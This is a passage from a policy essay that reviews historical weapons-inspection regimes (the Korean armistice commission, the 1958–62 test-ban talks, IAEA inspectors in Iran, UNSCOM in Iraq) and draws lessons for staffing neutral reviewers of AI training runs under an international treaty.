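| Ports of entry | Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo, Sinanju | Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung, Kunsan |
| Original shipping documents | Inspectors could not see them | Inspectors could see them until April 1954 |
| Surprise checks | Impossible, because of the two-hour notice | From April 1954, inspectors had to apply to check troop rotations |
| Weapons reports over the same period, on the UN Command's count | 162, none mentioning aircraft | 1,969 |

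North Korea may have had reasons for secrecy besides hiding illegal weapons. In February 1954, Chinese and North Korean officers privately told the Poles and Czechoslovaks that the North was rebuilding its industry with equipment from the Soviet Union and its allies, and that many of the new factories had a military purpose. Import documents would reveal how fast the work was going, which the officers considered a state secret. This is the transparency-security tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state that complied with the armistice might still have hidden its import documents, so an inspector who was denied access could not tell whether the state was hiding illegal weapons or protecting other secrets. Reviewers would face the same problem if an AI company withheld part of a training file.

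### Instructions from China

The record of that private talk comes from the Czech foreign ministry's archives. Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, describes the find in a chapter of Hays and Polišenská's *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (2018). Between August 1953 and June 1954, Polish and Czechoslovak members held about a hundred secret meetings with Chinese and North Korean officers. Records of about fifty survive. Typically, a Chinese officer described the situation and told the two delegations what line to take in the next day's session. When the Czechoslovak chief asked about social invitations in the South, he learned that Polish and Czechoslovak officers had to accept or refuse each one together.

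The surviving minutes describe one inspection in detail. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit the airfield at Uiju, in the North, where it believed jet fighters had arrived in crates since the armistice. That day a Chinese officer, Bi Ti Lun, told the Poles and Czechoslovaks to delay the team by disputing the need for it, saying "We need to gain time." The team arrived on the afternoon of 14 October and found aircraft but no crates. The Swiss member asked for the flight log to see whether the aircraft had been there before the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks then proposed a joint report saying that the aircraft dated from the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so the commission sent no report.

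Five days later a Czechoslovak delegate criticised the Chinese for wasting the delay. He said they had more than 46 hours and could have emptied the airfield of everything except bombed-out planes, and Bi Ti Lun thanked him for the criticism.

Deadlock could also protect the South. In August 1953 the Communist side asked for an investigation of prison camps there, saying the UN Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross workers. All four states took part but could not agree on what they had found, and that inquiry also produced no joint report.

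The UN Command accused the commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying in the South, and it was right about the Poles, at least. Hańderek, in *North Korea Revelations from the Polish Archives*, writes that the Poles used the commission to collect intelligence in South Korea and helped the North avoid unexpected inspections. A later study of Polish and American archives adds that Seoul and Washington used the spying as an argument for curbing the commission (Hańderek, *The activities of Polish military intelligence*, 2025). Both governments also had other reasons for wanting the inspectors gone.

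Individual officers had little freedom to disobey their governments. Time reported that Jan Hajdukiewicz, a Polish member of an inspection team, escaped by running to an American major at a South Korean airfield just before his flight north. A Czechoslovak officer who knew about the secret meetings tried to kill himself after bad news from home and ended up in an American medical facility. According to a Czechoslovak report, the Chinese wanted him moved even if the journey killed him, or kept from talking by other means.

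Some Czech writers have suggested that the Swedes and Swiss defended the Americans in much the same way. Smetánka rejects this after reading the Czech files, but those files might not record private dealings between the Swiss and American governments. The Swiss papers are better evidence, and they show that the Swiss government was politically close to the West but constantly worried about appearing to serve it. Sweden and Switzerland also both refused a request that mattered a great deal to the American government.

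### The neutrals ask to leave

Sweden and Switzerland thought the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, on which they both served, was useless. On 15 April 1954 both governments sent memoranda saying that they might have to reconsider taking part, and the Swiss asked the two sides to consider closing it down. In December a Swedish diplomat told the UN that a small country could not keep so many qualified people on a task they had no means of carrying out.

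The United States and South Korea also wanted to end the commission, so if the neutrals left, they would appear to be doing Washington a favour. Zala and colleagues note the paradox that Switzerland took the job despite fears for its neutrality and then stayed to protect that neutrality. The Swedes and Swiss proposed smaller teams and a commission that would mainly analyse reports.

The memoranda alarmed China. Within a week Chinese officers were telling the Poles and Czechoslovaks not to obstruct inspections. In August 1954 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called the generals to Beijing and told them to keep the commission alive, so that people would blame the Americans if it collapsed. The Swedes and Swiss were bored in the North, and he wanted them to have plenty to do and live more comfortably there. In September, for the first time, all four delegations agreed on a joint report about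 troops and equipment.

Relations with the South kept worsening. Around New Year 1955 the South Korean police chief urged the Poles and Czechoslovaks to leave "peacefully", since he could not guarantee their safety. On 31 January the head of the UN Command proposed abolishing the commission and cancelling the limits on troops and weapons.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. It blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction, and did not mention its own restrictions. The neutral members agreed to withdraw their teams provisionally. The final order gave the commission's secretariat four hours to act. The commission met after midnight on 9 June and recalled the remaining teams from both North and South, and all of them were back at Panmunjom by 12 June. The suspension violated the armistice, which allowed changes only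 by mutual consent.

A year later, on 21 June 1957, the UN Command also declared that it was no longer bound by the limit on new weapons, as Time's *The End of 13D* describes. The American secretary of state had already said that nuclear warheads would go to South Korea. The historian Kim Bo-Young, whom Jonsson cites, argues that the inspectors were expelled in 1956 to prepare for such weapons. American officials certainly handled the two matters together. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a chapter of official papers from 1956, has "The Question of the Introduction of Advanced Weapons Into Korea" as the other half of its title.

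### The commission since 1956

The commission survived as a small office that reviewed reports on troop movements. South Korea and the UN Command began to value it once it could no longer hinder rearmament. They saw it as a sign that the armistice still held, and feared that closing it would give the North a propaganda victory. The two sides also came to use it to pass messages. After North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations tried to mediate through their North Korean contacts.

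After communism fell in Europe, North Korea no longer wanted the countries it had nominated to the commission, because they were no longer friendly to it. Czechoslovakia had become a democracy and opened relations with South Korea. When it split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor and made the delegation leave, as a Czech ambassador recalled in The Korea Times (2013). North Korea expelled the Polish delegation in 1995. Both countries still met the armistice's definition of neutral, since neither had sent combat troops to Korea.

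The Swedes and Swiss are still at Panmunjom. The Swiss general Urs Gerber told The Korea Times (2015) that he had never felt threatened there, although North Korean soldiers stood thirty metres away. He attributed this to the commission's impartiality, though it may also help that the commission no longer carries out inspections.

### Why the inspections failed, and what this means for AI

The choice of states damaged the commission's work. Without the Poles and Czechoslovaks, the commission could probably have reached Uiju sooner and reported that the base commander had refused to show the log. The report would not have shown when the aircraft arrived, but it would have recorded the refusal with all the inspectors' backing. The mistake was to accept a definition of neutrality that was easy to check but had little to do with loyalty. It would be the same mistake to define a state as neutral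 in an AI treaty because it had no frontier developer. Letting each power reject any country the other proposed would be safer, though it might leave very few.

The even split turned these loyalties into deadlock, but the four states could still agree under the same rule. They issued a joint report in September 1954, after China had changed its instructions. A fifth member would have helped with some decisions. A separate commission on prisoners of war had the same four states with India in the chair, so either bloc could be outvoted. The Czechoslovaks boasted of defeating a Swedish and Swiss proposal there after 27 rounds of voting. When the Indian chairman later ended the interviews with prisoners, the Swedes and Swiss supported him, while the Poles and Czechoslovaks called his decision illegal. India's vote produced decisions, but the losing side did not accept them. Sweden and Switzerland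 refused to endorse the final report and wrote their own.

When the Korean commission could not agree, the suspected build-up went ahead, so deadlock favored the side under inspection. If an AI developer needs approval before starting a training run, deadlock would instead stop the run and favor the developer's rival. A state could slow a competitor just by having its allies on the review team keep asking for more documents. The treaty could let a run go ahead if the team had not decided by a deadline, but then the developer's allies would have a reason to stall. An odd number of reviewers would reduce the problem, provided that the one with the deciding vote was independent.

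North Korea's obstruction would have defeated inspectors from any country. An all-Swiss team would have seen the same apples at Sinuiju. North Korea chose both the trains that inspectors saw at Manpo and the paperwork, so the two always matched. A developer could likewise submit a spotless file and then train a different model, or use an undeclared data centre. Reviewers of any nationality would need a way to check that the code they had read was the code running on the chips. The checkpoints in the MIRI draft would help with declared runs but not with hidden ones.

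Finally, the two sides stopped wanting the limits, if they had ever wanted them equally. North Korea was rearming. The UN Command said it had kept to the rules and was left with obsolete equipment, because it could replace old weapons only with the same type. The United States would probably have expelled any inspectors who blocked new weapons in 1956, although Polish spying gave it a better excuse. AI developers could complain of obsolescence much sooner, because a limit on computing power or training methods may look out of date within a year or two. A government that believes its rival is cheating will be reluctant to wait while a commission of neutral states discusses a revision.

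## Why could the nuclear powers not agree on neutral staff for test-ban posts?

From October 1958 to January 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated in Geneva over a ban on nuclear tests. They planned a worldwide network of monitoring posts and argued for years about the nationality of the staff. By the end of 1960 they had agreed on who would fill two-thirds of the technical jobs. In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that no individual could be neutral. The talks broke down, though probably more because of disagreement over inspections and a Soviet decision to resume testing than because of the staffing dispute.

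Geneva is a closer precedent for AI review than the Korean commission, because the staff would have had to interpret technical evidence.

### What the posts would do

In the summer of 1958, a conference of scientists from both sides designed the network. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the talks, the plan included 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, roughly the 180 posts that newspapers mentioned. The staff would use instruments to record earth tremors, sound waves and radiation around the clock, and would collect samples of radioactive debris. Under the Soviet proposal of December 1958, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva*, they would also search the records for signs of an explosion and report to an international commission and the host government.

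Large explosions in the open air were easy to detect from a distance, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first movement on a seismic record is a clue. Background tremors can hide that movement when the signal is weak. A state might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Instruments could do much of the monitoring, but in doubtful cases "human verification is still necessary", according to The Press' *Neutral Mediation At Geneva* (1962).

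A dishonest operator could tamper with a signal as well as misread a record. Each delegation argued in elaborate technical detail about how the other side's staff might muffle a real signal or fake one.

### Foreign staff or the host's own

The first Western plan gave each post 61 staff. The 32 technical and eight communications staff would all be foreign, while the 21 support workers could be local. The whole network would have employed about 10,000 people on land, more than twice as many as the United Nations Secretariat. About 1,700 of them would have needed the equivalent of a British university degree or an American master's. People with those qualifications were far easier to find than engineers with frontier AI experience are now. The arguments that Jacobson and Stein record are mostly about loyalty.

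The West's plan for what it called international staffing did not require neutral staff. As first outlined, it would have allowed the organisation to staff a post in Siberia with Americans.

Under the Soviet plan, each post would have up to thirty specialists, all citizens of the host country and four or five of them with higher education. The other side would send one or two "controllers" to seal the instruments, watch whenever anyone removed records, and sign the post's reports, adding a dissent if they disagreed with the local chief. In countries outside the two alliances, both sides would send controllers. The chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said repeatedly that the West and the Soviet Union would "control" each other, by which he meant check. By March 1959 he had accepted four or five controllers at each post.

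Western delegates objected that local staff who suspected a violation would be torn between their country and the control organisation, and might well choose their country. The Soviet delegates replied that international bodies already had mostly Western staff, so Soviet citizens might never get the important jobs. The Press' *Deadlock at Geneva* (1959), an Associated Press report, describes a session on 13 February at which the Soviet delegates asked how Moscow could be sure that international staff would not falsely discredit it or cover up any cheating by the United States and Britain. They said they would not trust such staff even at posts in India, Sweden or Mexico.

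These were reasonable questions, but they also applied to the Soviet plan, since a Western controller could write a false dissent too. Seismic records at least made lies easier to expose. Several posts would usually pick up the same tremor, and scientists in Moscow and Washington could read copies of the same traces and judge for themselves. A government accused on the basis of a secret AI training file would not have that protection.

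The American position was also inconsistent. While the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, argued in Geneva that only international staff could guarantee honest readings, an expert panel in the United States was proposing large numbers of unmanned stations. Tsarapkin exploited the contradiction. At one point the US Atomic Energy Commission held that no instrument operated by Soviet technicians could be considered reliable.

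On 4 February 1959, Konni Zilliacus, a British member of parliament, proposed that citizens of uncommitted countries, chosen from an agreed panel of experts, make up the majority at each post. According to Hansard (1959), the record of parliamentary debates, the government replied that British proposals already allowed for a considerable proportion of neutrals, whereas the Soviet ones would exclude them altogether. The claim about the Soviet proposals was not quite accurate, because under them Swedes would have run the posts in Sweden. But neither side at the Geneva talks proposed a neutral majority.

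### The argument over the last third

Over the next eighteen months the two sides moved much closer together.

| Date | Proposal for the technical staff of a post |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1958 | West: 32 foreigners and no host nationals |
| December 1958 | Soviet Union: up to 30 host nationals, with one or two foreign controllers |
| By March 1959 | Soviet Union: four or five foreign controllers |
| May 1959 | West: a limited number of host nationals may serve |
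| July 1959 | West: one third Soviet, one third American and British, one third from other countries in the treaty |
| December 1959 | Soviet Union: accepts the thirds, if the last one is divided equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries |
| May 1960 | West: outside the three nuclear powers, host nationals have first claim on the last third |
| June 1960 | Britain: appointments to the last third must balance Soviet and Western interests equally |

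In February 1959, when the West was offering a version of this formula only for countries without nuclear weapons, the Associated Press described the last third as neutral. The general offer in July opened that third to any other country in the treaty, including allies. Tsarapkin immediately saw that the Administrator, the official in charge of the organisation, could fill it entirely from Western states and give the West two-thirds of the staff at every post.

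The Western delegates refused to write fixed shares into the treaty. They argued that some countries did not fit into three groups, that alignments change, and that the Administrator needed some freedom to recruit. These points were true, but without fixed shares the Soviet Union would have had to trust the Administrator's hiring decisions. China could object for the same reason to an AI review body that was free to recruit "neutral" experts from American companies.

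The dispute was largely about how many allies each side could bring, and neither formula gave neutral experts much of a role. The Soviet formula would have given them a ninth of the technical jobs, or three or four at a post with 32 technical staff. The Western formula could have given them anything from none to a third. Britain's wording of June 1960 came close to meeting the Soviet demand for balance, but Moscow did not accept it. The two sides also disagreed about who should lead a post. The Soviet Union said the head had to be a national of the host country, which the West ruled out.

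The three powers did agree on how to handle concerns about individual staff members. Under an annex adopted in October 1960, the Administrator would tell a government in advance which staff were coming to its territory, and the government could comment on any of them. All three powers said governments should seldom object. A government could also insist on replacing someone who abused the privileges of the post.

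Under the same annex, a Soviet or American employee would have had immunity at home for official acts, but few of the other privileges that foreign colleagues enjoyed. Jacobson and Stein quote a legal authority who thought that international officials need protection from their own state at least as much as from any other. Such protection would matter in AI review too, because a Chinese reviewer on a mixed team might face more pressure from Beijing than from Washington.

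### "No neutral men"

By the summer of 1960 the three powers had also agreed on much of the organisation's top structure. A single Administrator, most likely from an uncommitted country, would run it with five deputies, one from an uncommitted country and two from each side. A Control Commission of member states would oversee them, but the powers still disputed its membership.

When the talks resumed on 21 March 1961, the new Kennedy administration was ready to offer concessions, including equal numbers for East and West on the Commission, with four states each and three uncommitted ones. Before the Western delegates could speak, Tsarapkin attacked the idea of a single head. He demanded a council of three, with one member each for the Soviet Union and its allies, the Western powers and their allies, and the neutral states. This proposal became known as the troika.

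Khrushchev's main grievance was the UN's operation in the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council had authorised the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to give military assistance to the Congolese government. That government then split into rival groups, each with foreign supporters, and the resolution did not specify which one to help. Hammarskjöld had to make many decisions himself, and Moscow concluded that he was working for the West, even though he came from Sweden, a country widely respected as neutral.

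In an interview at Sochi on 10 April 1961, Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961) and a lecture by Hammarskjöld both quote this line, which Lippmann reported. Khrushchev made the same point to President Kennedy in Vienna at the beginning of June. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy told congressional leaders that Khrushchev had insisted on the troika and said there was no such thing as a neutral person. Time quotes Tsarapkin as saying, "We are never again going to be caught with a neutral".

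On 26 July 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that the Soviet Union could not trust Hammarskjöld, or anyone else who might act as master in its country on behalf of the West, because it would have no means of responding. He added that Moscow had been willing to sign earlier because it had trusted the Americans more (Soviet minutes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, Wilson Center, 1961).

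Lippmann took the slogan to mean that the Soviet Union would cooperate only if it had a veto over administration as well as policy. Western governments read the troika the same way. Tsarapkin said the three members would "act in agreement", but never said whether they would vote. The Soviet memorandum quoted in *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia* defends the council as a way to stop either side from gaining an advantage. But if all three had to agree, one member could have held up the organisation's daily work, including inspections that the treaty was supposed to guarantee. Time reported that few neutral governments supported the idea, because they had seen how the Soviet veto could paralyse international bodies.

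Hammarskjöld, whom Khrushchev had attacked, replied in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). He accepted that officials have their own sympathies and ideals, but asked them to notice those reactions and keep them from influencing their decisions, as a judge must. Two weeks later he told a press conference that there may be no neutral man, but a person of integrity can still take neutral action.

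This did not fully answer Moscow, because a government can't see into an official's conscience, and a biased official may sincerely believe he is fair. More practically, Hammarskjöld said that officials should follow written rules and precedents, report fully to the member states and consult committees that represent opposing views. He also wanted most of the staff to have permanent posts, because someone on loan from a government for a year or two depends on that government for the next job. He pointed out that the Soviet Union was not the only government to distrust international officials. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities had publicly investigated the loyalty of their own citizens at the UN.

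The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, suggested a different approach in April 1962. Washington would stop haggling over the number of sites and instead name the scientists who would run the stations in the Soviet Union, such as the physicists Hans Bethe and Leo Szilard. Soviet scientists already knew many such people from conferences, and the paper thought that few would believe they were working for the CIA. The proposal was less even-handed about Soviet inspectors, whom the paper also wanted the State Department to choose. But a government may well trust a known person more than an unknown citizen of a neutral country.

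### The eight-nation memorandum

In March 1962 discussion of the test ban moved to a larger disarmament committee in Geneva, which had eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). In a joint memorandum on 16 April, the eight proposed building on the observation posts that countries already had, which would remove the need for thousands of international staff. A small international commission of highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would examine the data and report on any suspicious event.

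The memorandum was the clearest of the proposals for neutral expert judgement. National staff would collect the data, and the neutrals would interpret it. Its weakness was the procedure for events the commission could not identify. The country concerned had to supply more facts and could invite the scientists to visit the site. The Soviet Union took this to mean that a visit required an invitation, while the Western powers wanted a duty to admit inspectors. Both sides were willing to negotiate from the memorandum because each could read it differently.

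An AI body could divide the work the same way, with national staff checking the raw files and a neutral panel judging disputed cases. But the eight states assumed that national posts would send their data to the test-ban panel. An AI developer would have to show the AI panel at least part of the training file, or the panel would be judging someone else's summary.

### How much did staffing matter?

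The best evidence that the dispute over neutral staff mattered comes from Khrushchev, who gave Lippmann three reasons for his pessimism about a test ban: the number of inspections the West demanded, France's nuclear weapons programme, and the single neutral administrator. He was most emphatic about the last. The Soviet Union had resisted a powerful executive from the start, so the troika was not a pretext invented in 1961. It had also tied staffing to other questions. For example, it offered to give up its veto over the appointment of inspectors and technical staff if the West accepted its formula for dividing the jobs.

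Jacobson and Stein conclude that disputes about the control organisation were not the main obstacle in mid-1960, when progress slowed sharply. The two sides had compromised so often by then that they could probably have settled the rest. But the political climate had changed in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed.

The number of inspections was harder to agree on. The Soviet Union offered three a year on the territory of each nuclear power. Khrushchev told Lippmann that the Western figure, which he gave as 21 or perhaps 19, amounted to demanding complete reconnaissance of his country. He feared leaks, whereas the dispute over the posts was mostly about false reports. New American seismic data, presented in January 1959, made the problem worse because they seemed to show that many more events would need an inspection than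 the scientists had expected.

By 1961 the Soviet government may no longer have wanted a treaty. In April the American delegation reported that its Soviet counterparts would not budge "in even the most minute particular", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kennedy came home from Vienna believing that Moscow had lost interest, perhaps because of Chinese pressure. Khrushchev told McCloy that there was no such pressure, but that weapons designers were pushing for tests and a ban would be pointless while France kept testing. Jacobson and Stein reason that the Soviet Union must have been well into preparing that autumn's large test series when Tsarapkin demanded the troika in March.

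On 30 August 1961 the United States proposed that citizens of uncommitted states fill half the places on inspection teams in the territory of the three nuclear powers, its most generous offer to the neutrals. The side not being inspected would supply the leader and the other half of the team. The Soviet Union announced that evening that it would resume testing, and the delegates never discussed the offer. In November the Soviet Union proposed a treaty with no international staff, in which each country would rely on its own detection systems.

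Later events also suggest that staffing was not decisive. In August 1962 the United States said it could accept posts run by national staff under international supervision, which was close to the original Soviet plan, but no comprehensive ban followed. In April 1963 American officials were still looking for a way around the inspection issue, which The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) called the principal bar to agreement.

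The treaty the three powers signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It created no posts and no control organisation, because each side could detect most such tests with its own equipment. Underground tests, for which on-site staff would have been most useful, remained legal. Governments could similarly limit only the AI activities they can observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. They could not approve training runs in advance this way, because approval requires someone to read the developer's plans.

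## What do weapons inspectorates lose or gain by excluding nationalities?

The test-ban posts were never set up, so nobody knows how well they would have worked without Soviet or American staff. Other inspectorates have had to work without certain nationalities, and the effects have varied a lot. In 2007 Iran refused 38 nuclear inspectors, and inspections went on much as before. In 2023 it rejected several more, and the inspectorate lost about a third of its most experienced people for Iran. A UN team in Syria that reportedly included no citizens of the Security Council's permanent members still confirmed a large sarin attack.

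Nuclear inspectors have also followed the opposite rule, allowing only citizens of states with nuclear weapons to study a bomb design. Different people would read an AI training file under each rule.

### How an inspector gets permission

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian uses to weapons. Each inspector it sends needs the consent of the state concerned, through a procedure called designation. The IAEA's early rules, set out in *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), separate designation from recruitment. The agency's Board of Governors, which now has 35 member countries, approves a person as an inspector, and the inspected state then decides whether that person may work on its territory.

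Agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons follow a text that the board approved in 1972, as the IAEA (2013) explains in a legal guide. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text, which lays down these steps:

1. The Director General, who heads the agency, writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state replies within 30 days.
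3. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector.
4. If the state objects, either then or at any later time, the agency must propose somebody else.
5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the board "with a view to appropriate action".

A state can refuse an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without giving a reason, and it can object to a nationality as freely as to a person's record. Repeated refusals can be referred to the agency's board, but the safeguards agreement doesn't define how many count as repeated. The board's strongest power, reporting a state to the UN Security Council, depends on whether the agency can verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, not on the number of refusals. A government can therefore turn away many inspectors, as long as those who remain can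 account for its nuclear material.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The protocol also speeds up the designation of inspectors. In the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a state can still reject an inspector, but if it doesn't do so within three months, the inspector counts as designated. The state must then issue any visa the inspector needs within a month of a request, valid for at least a year and for multiple entries, so it can't keep the inspector out by withholding a visa. According to an IAEA guide for governments, most states accept inspectors tacitly anyway and reply only to refuse.

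### Thirty-eight inspectors in 2007

On 23 December 2006 the Security Council told Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, a process that can make reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb. On 17 January 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received a letter in which Iran objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted. Iran also declined ten proposed replacements for staff who had left. Both figures come from the IAEA's report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007). The agency asked Iran to reconsider, warning that it would have less flexibility and use its staff less efficiently, but had received no answer a month later.

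The agency did not publish the inspectors' nationalities. *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007) called the details of designation a confidential matter between the agency and the country. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) understood that Iran had picked out citizens of certain European countries and Canada. Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007) lists the nationalities as French, British, German and Canadian. But the Associated Press (2010) wrote that Iran had since been refusing inspectors from all five permanent members of the Security Council, which would include Russia and China. The 2007 accounts may describe the original 38 inspectors, and the 2010 report Iran's later practice.

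In Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007), an Iranian diplomat instead attributed the ban to unprofessional behavior by the inspectors. That explanation seems unlikely, because all 38 came from a handful of countries that had just voted for or supported sanctions.

The French ministry argued that it was not up to Iran to choose the nationalities of its inspectors. But the safeguards text largely allowed Iran to do this by objecting to inspectors one at a time. France had a better argument in the Security Council's resolution, which required Iran to cooperate as the agency requested.

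The refusals did little damage. The agency had more than 200 inspectors in its Iran pool, according to Oneindia (2007), and many of them worked there only occasionally. Iran had rejected 38, fewer than a fifth. A diplomat familiar with the operation thought only a few of the 38 were Iran specialists who helped prepare the sensitive reports to the board, and Fleming said enough inspectors remained. In its February report, the IAEA could still verify that Iran had not diverted any declared material. It could not rule out undeclared material, but it attributed this to missing information and access, not to a shortage of staff.

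According to the same report, Iran also declined on 23 January, for the time being, to allow remote monitoring at its main enrichment plant. The agency settled for frequent visits instead, provided the plant had no more than 500 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An inspectorate short of people would normally rely more on instruments, but the agency had to make more visits with fewer inspectors. An AI treaty that counted on software to make up for missing reviewers would have the same weakness if the developer's government could refuse the software too.

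### Losing the people who know most

Later refusals affected fewer inspectors and were more targeted. In 2010 Iran objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there and said their reporting was incorrect, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010). Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, expressed full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. Whether or not the reporting was correct, other inspectors could see that they might lose their access if they wrote an unwelcome report.

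In paragraph 67 of the first annex to its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran promised to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months, and to generally allow inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The clause did not oblige Iran to accept inspectors from the United States, which has had no diplomatic relations with it since 1980, or from Canada, which broke off relations in 2012, but Iran could still choose to accept them.

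Washington could accept the exclusion of American inspectors because it had a seat on the board that received the inspectors' findings, and Americans could still work at the agency's headquarters. American officials could also use the findings easily, for example by comparing the reported weight of enriched uranium with the limit in the deal. If neutral reviewers approved a Chinese training run, Washington would get little more than a verdict and would have to trust the reviewers' judgement.

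On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, shortly after removing another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that this removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for Iran, who had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. Iran's foreign ministry called the withdrawal retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

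Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted Iran to bar the inspectors, but condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran had barred 38 inspectors in 2007, so he was presumably referring to the expertise lost, since the number probably wasn't unprecedented. Two months later he was still calling it a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The board used something like the remedy for repeated refusals only in June 2024, when it called on Iran to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2025).

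The number of people excluded is therefore a poor measure of how much expertise an inspectorate loses. Suppose an AI review body had a hundred reviewers, ten of whom understood very large training runs. A government that refused three of those ten would remove only 3% of the staff but nearly a third of the expertise it had reason to fear. It could do so without mentioning nationality, but nationality would be a convenient excuse if the most skilled reviewers came from one country.

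The IAEA can also cope with states refusing its inspectors better than an AI body could. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, counts 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. They fall into three streams, which the agency compares with one another: what the state declares, what the agency collects itself, and other material such as news reports and tips from governments. Refusing inspectors mostly damages what the agency collects itself. A review before training depends almost entirely on the file and the people who read it.

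Most nuclear inspection is also measurement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes inspectors checking declared amounts of material, building layouts and surveillance equipment. The agency can train people from almost any country to do this work. Baker also found that the older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, while the stronger one under the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. For routine inspections, inspectors' access seems to have mattered more than their nationality.

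### Iran in 2025 and 2026

War then made designation a secondary issue. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the United States joined in, and their strikes hit nuclear sites. By the end of that month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA (2025)). By November some had returned and inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had spared (IAEA (2025), in Grossi's statement to the board). Another war began on 28 February 2026 and more nuclear facilities were hit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

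As of November 2026, Iran has not let inspectors of any nationality back into the sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters reports that the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and that no inspector has seen (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

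Two of the four governments pressing for access had objected long before to the removal of Western inspectors, but a team of only inspectors Iran liked could not get into Isfahan either. Najafi's complaint is partly right about incentives. A government that expects an attack has a reason to hide the location of its remaining equipment from inspectors of any nationality, because their findings go to a board that includes one of the attackers. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff.

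### Iraq expels the Americans

In 1997 Iraq tried to exclude Americans from UNSCOM, the special commission that the Security Council had set up after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. On 29 October Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with the commission's American staff and gave them a week to leave. The Security Council condemned this on 12 November, and the next day Iraq ordered the Americans out immediately.

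Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed the commission, withdrew most of the other inspectors too rather than continue without the Americans, and left a small staff in Baghdad. The inspectors, including the Americans, returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by the American Scott Ritter, complaining that Americans and Britons dominated it. Iraq had some grounds for suspicion, because American intelligence did use the inspections.

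Butler's response protected the principle that the inspected state does not choose the team, but it left Iraq with almost no inspectors for a week, which does little to punish a state with something to hide. The IAEA's practice of offering a substitute keeps the work going but gives the state more influence over who does it.

Butler's approach would be much stronger if training runs needed approval in advance. A developer could not start its run while the reviewers were gone, so a government that expelled them would hurt its own company. To keep that pressure on the government, the treaty would have to bar any run from starting without a full review team, however long the government held out.

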